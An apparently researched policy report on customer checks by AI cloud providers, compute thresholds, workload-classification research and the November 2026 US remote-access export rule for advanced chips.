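The draft defined a beneficial owner as an individual who had substantial control over the customer, or who owned or controlled at least 25% of it. If five people each own 20% of a company, none of them meets the ownership test, and the provider has to work out whether any of them has substantial control. The definition also covers only individuals, while the November 2026 rule depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A Singapore subsidiary of a widely held Shenzhen company may have no individual owner with 25%, so the provider could satisfy the definition by naming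 the managers, without ever recording the parent.

For training runs, a provider had to report any transaction it knew could let a foreign person train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. "Knowledge" had the same broad meaning as in export law. The report would give the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected dates, the type of accelerator and the measures to protect the finished model from theft. BIS put off setting the technical threshold.

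In one of the draft's examples, an American company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in computing credits. The American company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model. The reports would not cover an American company training the same model for itself.

The 2024 draft is not in force, so providers do not currently have to follow it. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the basis for the training-run reports and for the specific duties on foreign resellers. That revocation did not cover Executive Order 13984, his own earlier order. It probably still stands, since there is no known later revocation, and the Commerce Department could return to the identity checks. There is no known final rule under it.

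### California's duties on cluster operators

SB 1047 was a safety bill, so its checks applied to both American and foreign customers. They began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which until 2027 mainly meant one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. A California Assembly committee analysis called the duties "know your customer" requirements, but they were lighter than a bank's in some respects.

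| | Federal draft | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check | American cloud providers and resellers | Operators of clusters of at least 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Which customers | Foreign customers of any size | Any customer using enough to train a covered model |
| Beneficial owners | Yes, with a 25% test | No |
| Verification | Before opening the account | Validation if the customer repeatedly uses that much |
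| Training | Report foreign runs to the government | Assess whether the customer intends to train a covered model |
| Records | Two years after the account closes or was last used | Seven years |
| Cutting off service | Procedures for closing unverified accounts | Ability to shut down the customer's models promptly |

The cost condition would have weakened the California duty as computing became cheaper. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 27.8 million chip-hours. The run would cost $100 million at $3.60 per chip-hour but only $56 million at $2. At the lower price, the same model would no longer count as a covered model, though it would be just as powerful.

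The bill was also vague about the period over which to measure computing power. A customer with 1,000 H100s has "sufficient" computing power for that run if it keeps them for a little over three years. An operator would have had to decide whether to count what the customer could do in a month, over the whole contract or over the life of the chips.

The federal and California penalties were very different. For a $50 million rental, the federal draft allowed a civil penalty of up to $100 million, twice the transaction's value. The California Legislature set a maximum of $50,000 for an operator's first violation and $10 million for a group of related violations. A large cloud company might well treat $50,000 as a minor expense, and banks' behaviour before 1985 suggests that duties without serious penalties don't change much.

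After the governor vetoed SB 1047, California enacted another AI safety bill, SB 53, in September 2025. Its duties fall on large developers, and the summary in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* mentions none for cluster operators. The American KYC expectations now in force come from the remote-access rule of November 2026. National Law Review explains that, under this rule, BIS expects exporters to keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers.

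### Four hard cases

**A shell company.** A company that registered in Singapore last month asks for 2,000 H100s. Its only director is a local agent who does the same job for many other companies, and its real owner is a Chinese developer. Under SB 1047, the operator could have recorded the company's name, payment details and stated purpose without asking who owned it. The federal draft required the owners' names, but the agent could have supplied false ones. The provider can find its best clues outside the identity papers, by checking who pays the bills and where people log in from, and by asking why a month-old company with no staff needs so many chips.

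Egan and Heim hoped that a new American register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the register. A provider therefore can't rely on it to find out who owns a new Delaware company. Under the federal draft, such a company would have avoided the identity checks if it had convinced the provider that it and its owners were American.

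**A reseller's customer.** If an American provider rents 5,000 H100s to a Malaysian reseller, which rents them to someone else, the provider may never meet the final customer. Banks have a similar problem when they hold an account for a foreign bank, and they deal with it by examining that bank's own checks on its customers. The federal draft likewise required foreign resellers to run identification programmes to the American standard. A provider had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that a reseller hadn't fixed its failings. SB 1047 referred only to the operator's "customer", which in this example is the reseller.

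The federal approach is better, but it gets weaker with each additional reseller. If the Malaysian reseller's customer is also a reseller, the American provider depends on the Malaysian company to supervise that customer. The provider's contracts could bar anyone from renting the chips out again without its permission, which would at least give it grounds to cut off a reseller that did so secretly.

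A customer's ownership can change after the provider has checked it. Suppose a start-up in Kuala Lumpur passes every check and signs a one-year contract for 10,000 H100s, and a company in Beijing buys it four months later. The federal draft required providers to have procedures for making customers report new beneficial owners and for periodically checking that customers' information was still right, but it didn't say how often to check. If the provider checked once a year, the new owner could have the cluster for eight months, long enough for two runs of 10²⁶ operations.

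A contract can require the customer to tell the provider before it is sold, and allow the provider to suspend service until it has checked the buyer. This still depends on the customer's honesty, so the provider should also monitor company registers and the news for its largest customers. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists later changes of use among the questions companies must now ask under the November 2026 rule.

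If a university rents 2,000 H100s for a year for 300 students and researchers to use, the provider knows exactly who its customer is but almost nothing about who is computing what. Because a university has no shareholders, the people with substantial control are its senior managers, who may never have heard of the projects. If the university is American, the federal draft wouldn't have required the provider to verify the university's foreign students, because the university shares its computing power with them rather than reselling it.

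A threshold based on chip-hours also works badly here. Running all year, the 2,000 chips supply 17.5 million chip-hours, more than the 14 million that could be enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The university would therefore cross the threshold even if no project used more than 1% of the total. The university is better placed than the provider to monitor individual projects. It could keep a list of users, limit each project's use and tell the provider if one project came near the threshold.

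### Privacy and the limits on what providers keep

Cloud customers have good reasons to limit what their provider knows about them. Records of chip use can show when a developer is training a new model and how large it will be, and the provider may be a competitor, as Google is to Anthropic. A file of owners' home addresses and identity numbers would also attract thieves. Commenters on the federal plan wanted it to be consistent with European and Californian privacy law.

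Egan and Heim answer that providers already have the billing data, and that the scheme needs no access to a customer's code or training data. This is true of checking whether a customer has crossed the threshold, which takes only a count of chip-hours. But their claim that the approach needs no privacy trade-off is too strong, because their own list of possible requirements includes IP addresses, large data transfers to certain countries and personal details of the owners. A provider can collect all of this without reading the customer's files, but much of it isn't in the billing data.

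A high threshold protects privacy best, because it leaves most people out completely. The federal draft had no threshold for its identity checks, and it defined infrastructure as a service broadly enough to include proxy services, which people use to hide their internet address. The draft exempted Americans, but a provider would still have to collect information from everybody to work out who is American. The privacy objection to such a duty is strong. It is weaker when the duty covers only a few dozen companies that each rent thousands of accelerators, because they have less claim to anonymity than someone renting a small server.

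SB 1047 would have required the operator to keep customer records and give them to the Attorney General on request, so the state would not have had a standing database of customers. The federal draft also left identity records with the provider, limited access to employees who needed them, and suggested encryption. However, it required providers to send details of foreign training runs to the government automatically. Keeping records with the provider makes mass surveillance harder, but the government also can't notice a developer that has split its work among six providers unless it asks all six.

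Under California's SB 1047, an operator could reduce the personal data it collected by asking a corporate customer for company contact details instead of information that identified a particular employee. Beneficial owners would still have to be named, because a record that omits the owner can't expose a shell company. A reasonable compromise would be to collect owners' names only above the threshold and delete them after a fixed period. Deleting them after two years, as in the federal draft, would limit the damage from a leak. Keeping them for seven, as in SB 1047, would give investigators longer to trace a model whose dangers became clear only after its release.

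## What a cloud provider can learn about a customer's workload

A cloud provider that knows exactly who is renting 10,000 H100s may still not know whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. It can get some idea without reading the customer's files, because the work affects the electricity meter and the network as well as the bill. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that governments should make use of this, and give providers four roles:

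| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securing systems | Guard the building, update firmware, protect the network and keep customers' systems apart, so that nobody steals a model | Good enough against opportunists, but not against state-backed hackers |
| Keeping records | Store who rented which chips and for how long, and hand this over when the law requires it | High, since providers already keep most of it for billing |
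| Verifying | Check the customer's identity, and whether its use of the chips matches what it declared | Likely for large training runs and large-scale inference, but not for details such as the training data |
| Enforcing | Withhold, limit or cut off computing power when a customer breaks the rules | High for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

A provider can't apply a rule about training unless it can tell that a customer is training. In June 2026, before the remote-access rule, the Washington security think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or to share that information with the government.

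### What the provider sees

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly |
| Electricity use, and traffic between servers and to the internet | Usually, for maintenance | Yes, by running the work less efficiently |
| How busy each chip's processing cores and memory are | Sometimes | Yes, by running the work less efficiently |
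| Code, training data and model settings | No | Not applicable |

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers often already collected the technical data to make their services run better.

Providers don't normally look at the customer data in the last row. Their terms of service generally stop them from opening it without permission, unless they need to keep the cluster working or the law compels them. A provider may therefore be fairly sure that a customer is training a large model without knowing its purpose, its training data or whether the developer has tested it for dangerous abilities.

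### Telling training from inference

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data. In the backward pass, the chips work out how each of the model's internal numbers should change. Finally, the chips update those numbers. Inference needs only the forward pass.

The pattern of the chips' activity is more useful for identifying training than the amount of computation. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat the same steps for weeks, exchange results at regular intervals and send little to the internet. They also use less power while updating the model's weights, when they mostly wait for data from memory. A service that answers users has a load that rises and falls with demand, and questions and answers constantly enter and leave the data centre. Training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, because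 the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. The provider can't identify training from this difference by itself, because it doesn't know how much text the chips are processing.

Developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, so a workload's use of low-precision numbers doesn't rule out training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rejects precision as a reliable test for this reason. It suggests watching whether the model's weights change in memory, and estimates that a method could be ready within three years. That would be more direct evidence of training, but the provider would have to monitor memory that its customers expect it to leave alone.

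Researchers have tested how well software can classify workloads from outside signals. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang and Chen, 2022) introduced a labelled dataset from a research computing centre. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on its records of more than 3,000 jobs were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. But they doubt that classifiers would match this in commercial clouds, because researchers ran many of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware.

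In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used a wider range of hardware, recording 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip in machines with up to eight chips. Once a second they took nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly labelled other work as training 3.06% of the time. It also identified ordinary training with over 99% accuracy on a type of chip that was not in the data used to build it. Some tools record each operation in more detail, but one that Rahman and Tajdari cite adds at least 1,200% to the running time, which no paying customer would accept.

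The nine readings pass through software, so anyone who controls that software could replace them with false ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings on that one chip, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier used only the power signal to separate training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen.

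In both studies, the researchers also tried to disguise training as something else. The classifiers did worse on some disguised runs, especially when they had not been trained on examples of that disguise, and improved after the researchers added examples. The disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's study cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a developer who rented 10,000 chips would get the work of about 3,100 to 7,200. That slowdown is a strong deterrent for a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, but a weak one for a small run.

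Neither study tested a cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari found training across several chips easier to recognise than training on one, which suggests that size helps. But a commercial cloud also runs much more unusual mixtures of work than a research team can assemble. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed two unsolved tasks: classifying workloads reliably without invading privacy, and doing so when customers try to cheat. The 2026 results are real progress on the first task, but on the second they cover only the evasion methods that the researchers thought of.

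### Estimating the size of a run

The provider can estimate the number of operations from the formula

C = N × t × P × U,

where N is the number of chips, t is the time in seconds, P is each chip's peak rate and U is utilisation, the share of the peak that the chips actually achieve. Suppose a customer uses 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. The H100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers is 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the total is

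10,000 × 7,776,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The provider knows N and t from the bill. It is less sure of P, because the peak is twice as high for 8-bit numbers and the bill doesn't show which number format the customer used. Utilisation is the least certain, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If it were 30% instead of 40%, the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁵, and at 50% it would be 3.8 × 10²⁵. Counters on the chips can narrow this range. Power readings help less, because power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

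The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model in this example would take about three times that many, and the provider could tell that, at any plausible utilisation, its customer had enough computing power to exceed the threshold.

### One run split over several providers

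If the developer divides the same run evenly among four providers, each supplies 2,500 chips and estimates about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so no provider sees a run above the 10²⁵ threshold. The developer's legal position doesn't change, because the Act counts all the computation used for training.

A provider would be harder to fool if it counted the most computation the chips could have done instead of its best estimate of what they did. At 100% utilisation, each of the four shares comes to 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the developer would need eight providers to get every share below the threshold. The provider would also flag customers who did far less than the maximum, but this is acceptable if the flag only leads to a question.

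Heim and colleagues expect splitting a training run across providers to be impractical for the largest models. Each new generation needs about ten times as much computing power as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay under it. This argument applies only to a threshold near the leading edge, and they considered the 10²⁶ operations in Executive Order 14110 to be one. With a lower threshold like the EU's, four providers are enough in the example.

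In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that providers pool their reports. Each provider would send a central body details of large jobs, with an identifier in place of the customer's name. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest flagging jobs from 10²⁴ upwards to catch the pieces of a divided run. The body would then add up a customer's jobs that ran one after another, or ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. In the example, all four providers would report their shares, and the body would find a total of 3.1 × 10²⁵.

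The body would also limit how fast a customer could compute without drawing scrutiny. Seferis and Fist would set this limit so low that a developer who stayed below it would need three or four years to train a leading model. If the model took 10²⁶ operations, the three-year limit would be about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. A customer using 10,000 H100s would exceed it on the first day, long before its total operations reached any threshold. If the customer split those chips evenly among four providers, the body would detect the excess only by adding up its use across all four.

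The burden of reporting depends heavily on where it starts. Reaching 10²⁴ operations takes about 325 H100s running for 90 days, which would rent for about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Few customers rent that much. If the EU wanted the same hundredfold margin below its own line, reporting would start at 10²³ operations, or 32 H100s for 90 days. Those chips fit in four servers, and many universities and start-ups use that many. Starting at 10²⁴ would be more sensible for the EU too, since a developer would still have to divide the run in the example among more than 30 providers to avoid being reported.

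Seferis and Fist's test also needs tightening. A provider would flag a job as "potentially training" if its total computation, its computing speed or the bandwidth between its servers passed a limit. Fast connections are standard in H100 clusters, so the bandwidth test alone could flag a large share of customers. Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed training runs. They assume extra inspections would cost little because so few companies can afford a leading model, but that assumption fails if the test flags everyone with a fast network.

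Pooling would also raise privacy and antitrust concerns, and providers would have to agree on a common way of counting. Governments would have to agree on who runs the body, because otherwise a developer could use a provider in a country that hadn't joined.

Even if providers pooled all their records, a customer could hide a training run by using shell companies or by splitting it into pieces that hardly need to exchange data. Seferis and Fist identify the second as the one case their method can't handle. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support leading training runs. That may be true of a whole run, but many more companies can supply 2,500 H100s. They argue from assumptions like this and didn't test the method on real cloud records.

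GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends monitoring use below the threshold partly because a rival country could send many small jobs to foreign clouds and keep its own chips free for training. None of the rented jobs would be a large training run, so only their combined total would stand out, and pooled reports could reveal it.

### Customers who are harder to observe

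A colocation company can measure the electricity and perhaps the internet traffic of its customer's servers, but it has no bill that lists the chips and no access to the machines. If the customer rents the servers out, the customer should have the duty to keep records. If it uses them for its own models, there is no independent provider. The same is true of Google when it trains on its own chips. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower schemes for such companies, because the developer and the provider have the same interest in hiding a violation. Inspectors could use a current probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's, but they would have to fit it inside the servers and would probably need to monitor the site continuously.

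Whole-server rental, which the industry calls "bare metal", leaves the provider with more information. The customer runs all the software on the machine, but the provider still controls the network, counts the servers and can measure their power use. The provider does lose a trustworthy source of readings from inside the chip. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would then need chips that protect and sign their own readings, with a fresh number each time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also favours hardware-backed classification, because it gives more confidence that a report came from the right chip.

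Encrypted computing, also called confidential computing, hides the customer's code and data, which the provider wasn't supposed to read anyway. The provider can still see the bill, the power use and the amount of network traffic, so encryption limits what it can learn less than the name suggests. A developer could also use the technology to prove to a regulator that it ran a certain safety test or left out a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. Nobody had fully validated this in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote.

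Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem. In this kind of training, a model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the chips update the model to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference. If it accounts for 80% of the computation, even a perfect second-by-second classifier would label only a fifth of the run as training. A provider that counted only that fifth would record a run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations as 6.2 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold.

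The provider could look for other signs of reinforcement learning, such as a cluster that generates huge amounts of text but sends little of it to users, or regular transfers of an updated model to the chips that generate the text. Neither sign is conclusive, since the company might instead be using a finished model to process its own archive. The two 2026 studies don't settle how well a classifier would detect reinforcement learning, because neither includes it among its ordinary training runs.

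A classifier can recognise fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, because it has the same forward pass, backward pass and update as other training. All the training that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was fine-tuning. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of the danger. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One server with eight H100s could do this in under four hours, using less than 1/200,000 of the EU threshold. Seferis and Fist cite research in which a team cheaply removed the safety training from a model that anyone could download. No threshold meant for large runs would catch that, and one low enough to catch it would cover almost everybody who rents a server.

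*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being useful to regulators. Fine-tuning is becoming more powerful, and developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute longer before it answers. A provider may then need to report the total computing power a customer uses, whatever its purpose.

### When to record, report, suspend or refuse

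A provider doesn't need grounds for suspicion to record who rented which chips, and for how long, for every large rental. It already has the bill, and the record does little harm if the provider keeps it in-house and deletes it on time. A provider that keeps these records should read them, because the law may presume that it knew what they contained.

Reporting needs a clear trigger. The simplest is total compute above a fixed threshold, since it doesn't depend on a classifier. Another is a mismatch with the customer's declared use, such as when a customer says it is serving users but its cluster's activity looks like a training run. Heim and colleagues propose that the provider ask the customer for an explanation, as a bank does with an unusual payment, and pass serious cases to the regulator.

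A provider should ask the customer before acting on a flag from the classifier, because flags can often be wrong. Suppose 20 of a provider's 1,000 large customers are training without having declared it. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would flag all or nearly all of the 20, along with about 30 of the other 980, so about three in five flags would be wrong. These rates come from 30-second samples. Monitoring for weeks would remove errors caused by brief odd readings, but not errors caused by legitimate work that always looks like training.

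Suspension needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake is expensive. A customer with 10,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour pays $480,000 a day, and a wrongful stop also delays its product. A developer that has saved its progress can resume training later, but if the provider has mistaken inference for training, suspension cuts off a live service and its users. The provider should therefore warn the customer and give it time to respond, except in an emergency or under a government order. It could also stop one job or reduce the number of chips instead of closing the account. Heim and colleagues want an appeals process, which matters more when the provider competes with its customer and would gain from a delay.

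Refusing a customer at the start does less damage than cutting it off halfway, so the provider should resolve as many questions as it can before the rental begins. It has good grounds to refuse if the law forbids the sale, if a very large customer won't say who owns it or what the chips are for, or if a developer can't show that it has given the government a notice the law requires. A classifier can't provide grounds for refusal at this stage because there is no workload to classify yet.

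Turning away customers can also deprive the government of information. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, argues that leaving cloud access open lets Washington see what Chinese technology companies are doing. A company that an American provider refuses may go to a provider that shares nothing with Washington. But open access gives the government useful information only if the provider keeps good records and the government can see them, and CNAS found that no binding rule guaranteed this as of June 2026.

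## The American remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent AI chips abroad that they couldn't buy. BIS had advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through grid or cloud computing fell outside its regulations, and repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also saw no export when a foreign customer ran a program on an American server, as long as the customer couldn't download the program or receive its code.

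From 17 November 2023, a BIS rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could no longer buy H100s without a licence. The rule didn't expressly mention renting, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips. According to a commentary in National Law Review (2026), much of this demand came from data centres that served Chinese customers, and some was probably due to smuggling.

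### The AI Diffusion Rule and the guidance of May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to deal with foreign data centres by vetting their operators. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centres join an existing programme for trusted foreign buyers. An operator that passed the government's review could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

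In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) replaced this with a much larger scheme, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into tiers, limited how many chips most of them could receive, and controlled exports of the weights (the internal numbers) of the most advanced closed AI models. A US Census Bureau notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), describes two kinds of approval for data centres. A "universal" validated end user would get a single authorisation for its data centres, and a "national" one would get approval for a particular country.

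The universal approval required a company to tell BIS 60 days before it moved chips between countries or built a data centre in a new one, according to the regulatory text on CustomsMobile. A company with headquarters in a listed allied country also could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the listed countries.

Smaller buyers could avoid licensing. Another Census Bureau notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Distributors couldn't use this exception, and the Bureau of Industry and Security required buyers to certify that they were still under the limit.

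In at least one place, the AI Diffusion Rule also treated renting out access to chips as transferring them. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, some buyers in allied countries had to promise not to transfer chips elsewhere, "including through the provision of Infrastructure-as-a-Service". For orders above 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s), BIS had to receive the promise before the first shipment.

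BIS never enforced any of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration told BIS officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed the tiers, the control on model weights and the data-centre approvals. The older programme for other trusted buyers remains in place.

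In the meantime, exporters had BIS guidance from May 2025, which advised them to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. A site of that size can run about 10,000 H100s, so the guidance did little to flag a smaller data centre, even one that rented every chip to a single Chinese company.

By January 2026, BIS was making some sales conditional on controls over remote access. Its rule on H200 exports to China, in the Federal Register (2026), requires the recipient to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. These requirements applied only to chips sold under that rule, and a company in Malaysia that already had H100s had no similar duty.

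### From renting a chip to transferring it

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale reads the announcement as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

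The new section 744.24 of the export regulations is an end-use control, meaning that the need for a licence depends on what somebody will do with the goods. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows that all of the following are true:

- the chip is going to a data centre outside the United States
- the data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP
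- that access is "to or for" companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo

The control covers advanced chips under 3A090, computers that contain them under 4A090, and related products, software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold by itself.

BIS still regulates the chip, and treats renting it out as a forbidden use. This is easy to apply to new shipments, because the exporter can ask about the intended use before sending the chip. For chips already abroad, BIS relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of use. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 to serve local banks, and in March 2027 wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. The chips stay in their racks, but BIS counts the new use as a transfer, so the Malaysian company must get a licence before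 the rental begins.

The duty applies to whoever has the hardware or is responsible for it, even if someone else imported it. WilmerHale points out that foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

A foreign manufacturer can't avoid the control by putting the chips in its own product. American export law normally allows a foreign-made machine to contain a small share of controlled American parts without being controlled itself. BIS has removed that allowance here for anyone who knows of the prohibited use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this a "see-through" provision, because BIS looks through the finished server to the chips inside.

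No standing exception applies, and BIS will consider licence applications case by case, which makes renting chips easier to approve than buying them. BIS would presume denial if a Chinese company applied to buy 1,000 H100s for its own data centre in Germany, but not if a German cloud company applied to rent the same chips to that company. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't explained which factors will decide these applications.

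### How much hardware reaches the threshold

BIS didn't translate 12 million TPP into numbers of chips. National Law Review worked out these approximate equivalents:

| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
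| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

Five GB200 racks would take up one short row in a data centre. Reaching the threshold will take fewer chips as hardware improves, unless BIS raises it.

The new threshold is less than half of the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders, but it counts only access given to restricted companies. The old allowance limited the chips that one buyer could receive in a year, and it excluded buyers in the restricted countries. A German cloud company can own 100,000 H100s without reaching the new threshold if it rents fewer than 758 of them to restricted companies.

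The threshold limits how quickly a customer can finish a large run, but not how much it can compute over time. A Chinese developer could stay under the threshold with 757 H100s, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, and do about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is more than twice the amount of training compute above which the EU presumes a model has systemic risk.

The law firms give different accounts of which customers' chips an operator must add together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to access for "a" restricted company and advises operators to track each customer group. The rule uses the plural "companies", and WilmerHale describes the total as the access that such companies receive. Under that reading, two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each at the same site would together exceed the threshold, so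 it is safer for an operator to add up their chips.

### Linked data centres

BIS also counts chips at different sites together if the data centres are linked, physically or digitally. The definition covers sites that use networking infrastructure to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole".

Suppose a cloud company gives a Chinese-owned customer 400 H100s in Frankfurt and another 400 in Paris. Each site provides

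400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP,

which is a little over half the threshold. If the sites are unlinked, the company needs no licence under section 744.24. If they are linked, the total is 12,665,600 TPP, and it does. Taking 43 chips away from the customer would bring the total down to 757 chips, just below the threshold.

BIS has set no minimum speed for the connection, so a 10 Gbit/s link could be enough to make sites in Frankfurt and Paris count as one cluster. The 2023 executive order would have treated them as separate clusters.

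Such a broad definition could also cover ordinary cloud services, which share resources and balance workloads across sites. A provider with 20 European data centres might rent 40 H100s in each to Chinese companies, for 20 unrelated jobs. If BIS considered the sites linked, the total would be 800 H100s, and the provider would need a licence even though none of its customers had anything like a training cluster. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key subjects for comments. It also suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted customers from the rest.

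A customer could still divide its work among unrelated companies. Eight of them could each rent it 750 H100s, or 11.87 million TPP, for a total of 6,000 chips. If the customer connected the eight sites through its own software and trained one model on them, the sites might meet the definition of linked data centres. But the control depends on knowledge, and the operators might not know about one another. The rule doesn't create a shared register of customers that would reveal the whole arrangement.

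### Who counts as a restricted customer

Because the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters counts, a provider has to check more than the address on the contract. It also needs a current list of countries, and even specialists' lists can be out of date. Katten's still includes Cambodia, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed from the arms-embargo group in February.

The words "to or for" extend the control beyond the company that signs in and uses the chips. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explains in the rule's preamble that the control covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. BIS calls the models "SI models", short for super intelligence, but seems to use "SI" for AI in general, since it also calls shopping recommendation software an "SI tool".

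The rule stops a Chinese developer from paying a Singapore start-up to rent the chips and do the training. It could also affect much more ordinary business. For example, a start-up with no Chinese owners might use 1,000 H100s and sell access to its model to hundreds of companies, including a bank in Shenzhen. The wording seems to cover this start-up because it provides a model to a restricted company. If BIS counted only the share of the chips that served the bank, the total would be far below 12 million TPP. If it counted all 1,000, almost any large AI developer with a Chinese client could bring its cloud provider under the control. BIS should settle this in the final version, because an operator can't apply the threshold without knowing which chips to count.

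### The two layers of customer checks

A chip seller usually knows the data centre it is selling to but not the data centre's customers. Under Note 3 to the new section, the data centre must therefore examine its customers, and the seller must obtain enough information about those checks to show BIS that it had no knowledge of a prohibited use.

The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to the preamble as quoted in National Law Review. This question is broader than the licence test, which depends on headquarters. If a Beijing developer turned its Singapore office into a separate company and kept 40% of the shares, the new company might no longer have a Chinese ultimate parent, but the data centre's operator would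 still have to ask about the 40%. Holland & Knight thinks the note may extend the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes companies owned or controlled from China as covered outright. The note has no percentage test like the 25% in the 2024 identity-check draft, so it is unclear how small a stake an operator can ignore.

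If the data centre refuses to answer or can't, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes the seller has "knowledge". The seller must then resolve the red flag or get a licence before shipping.

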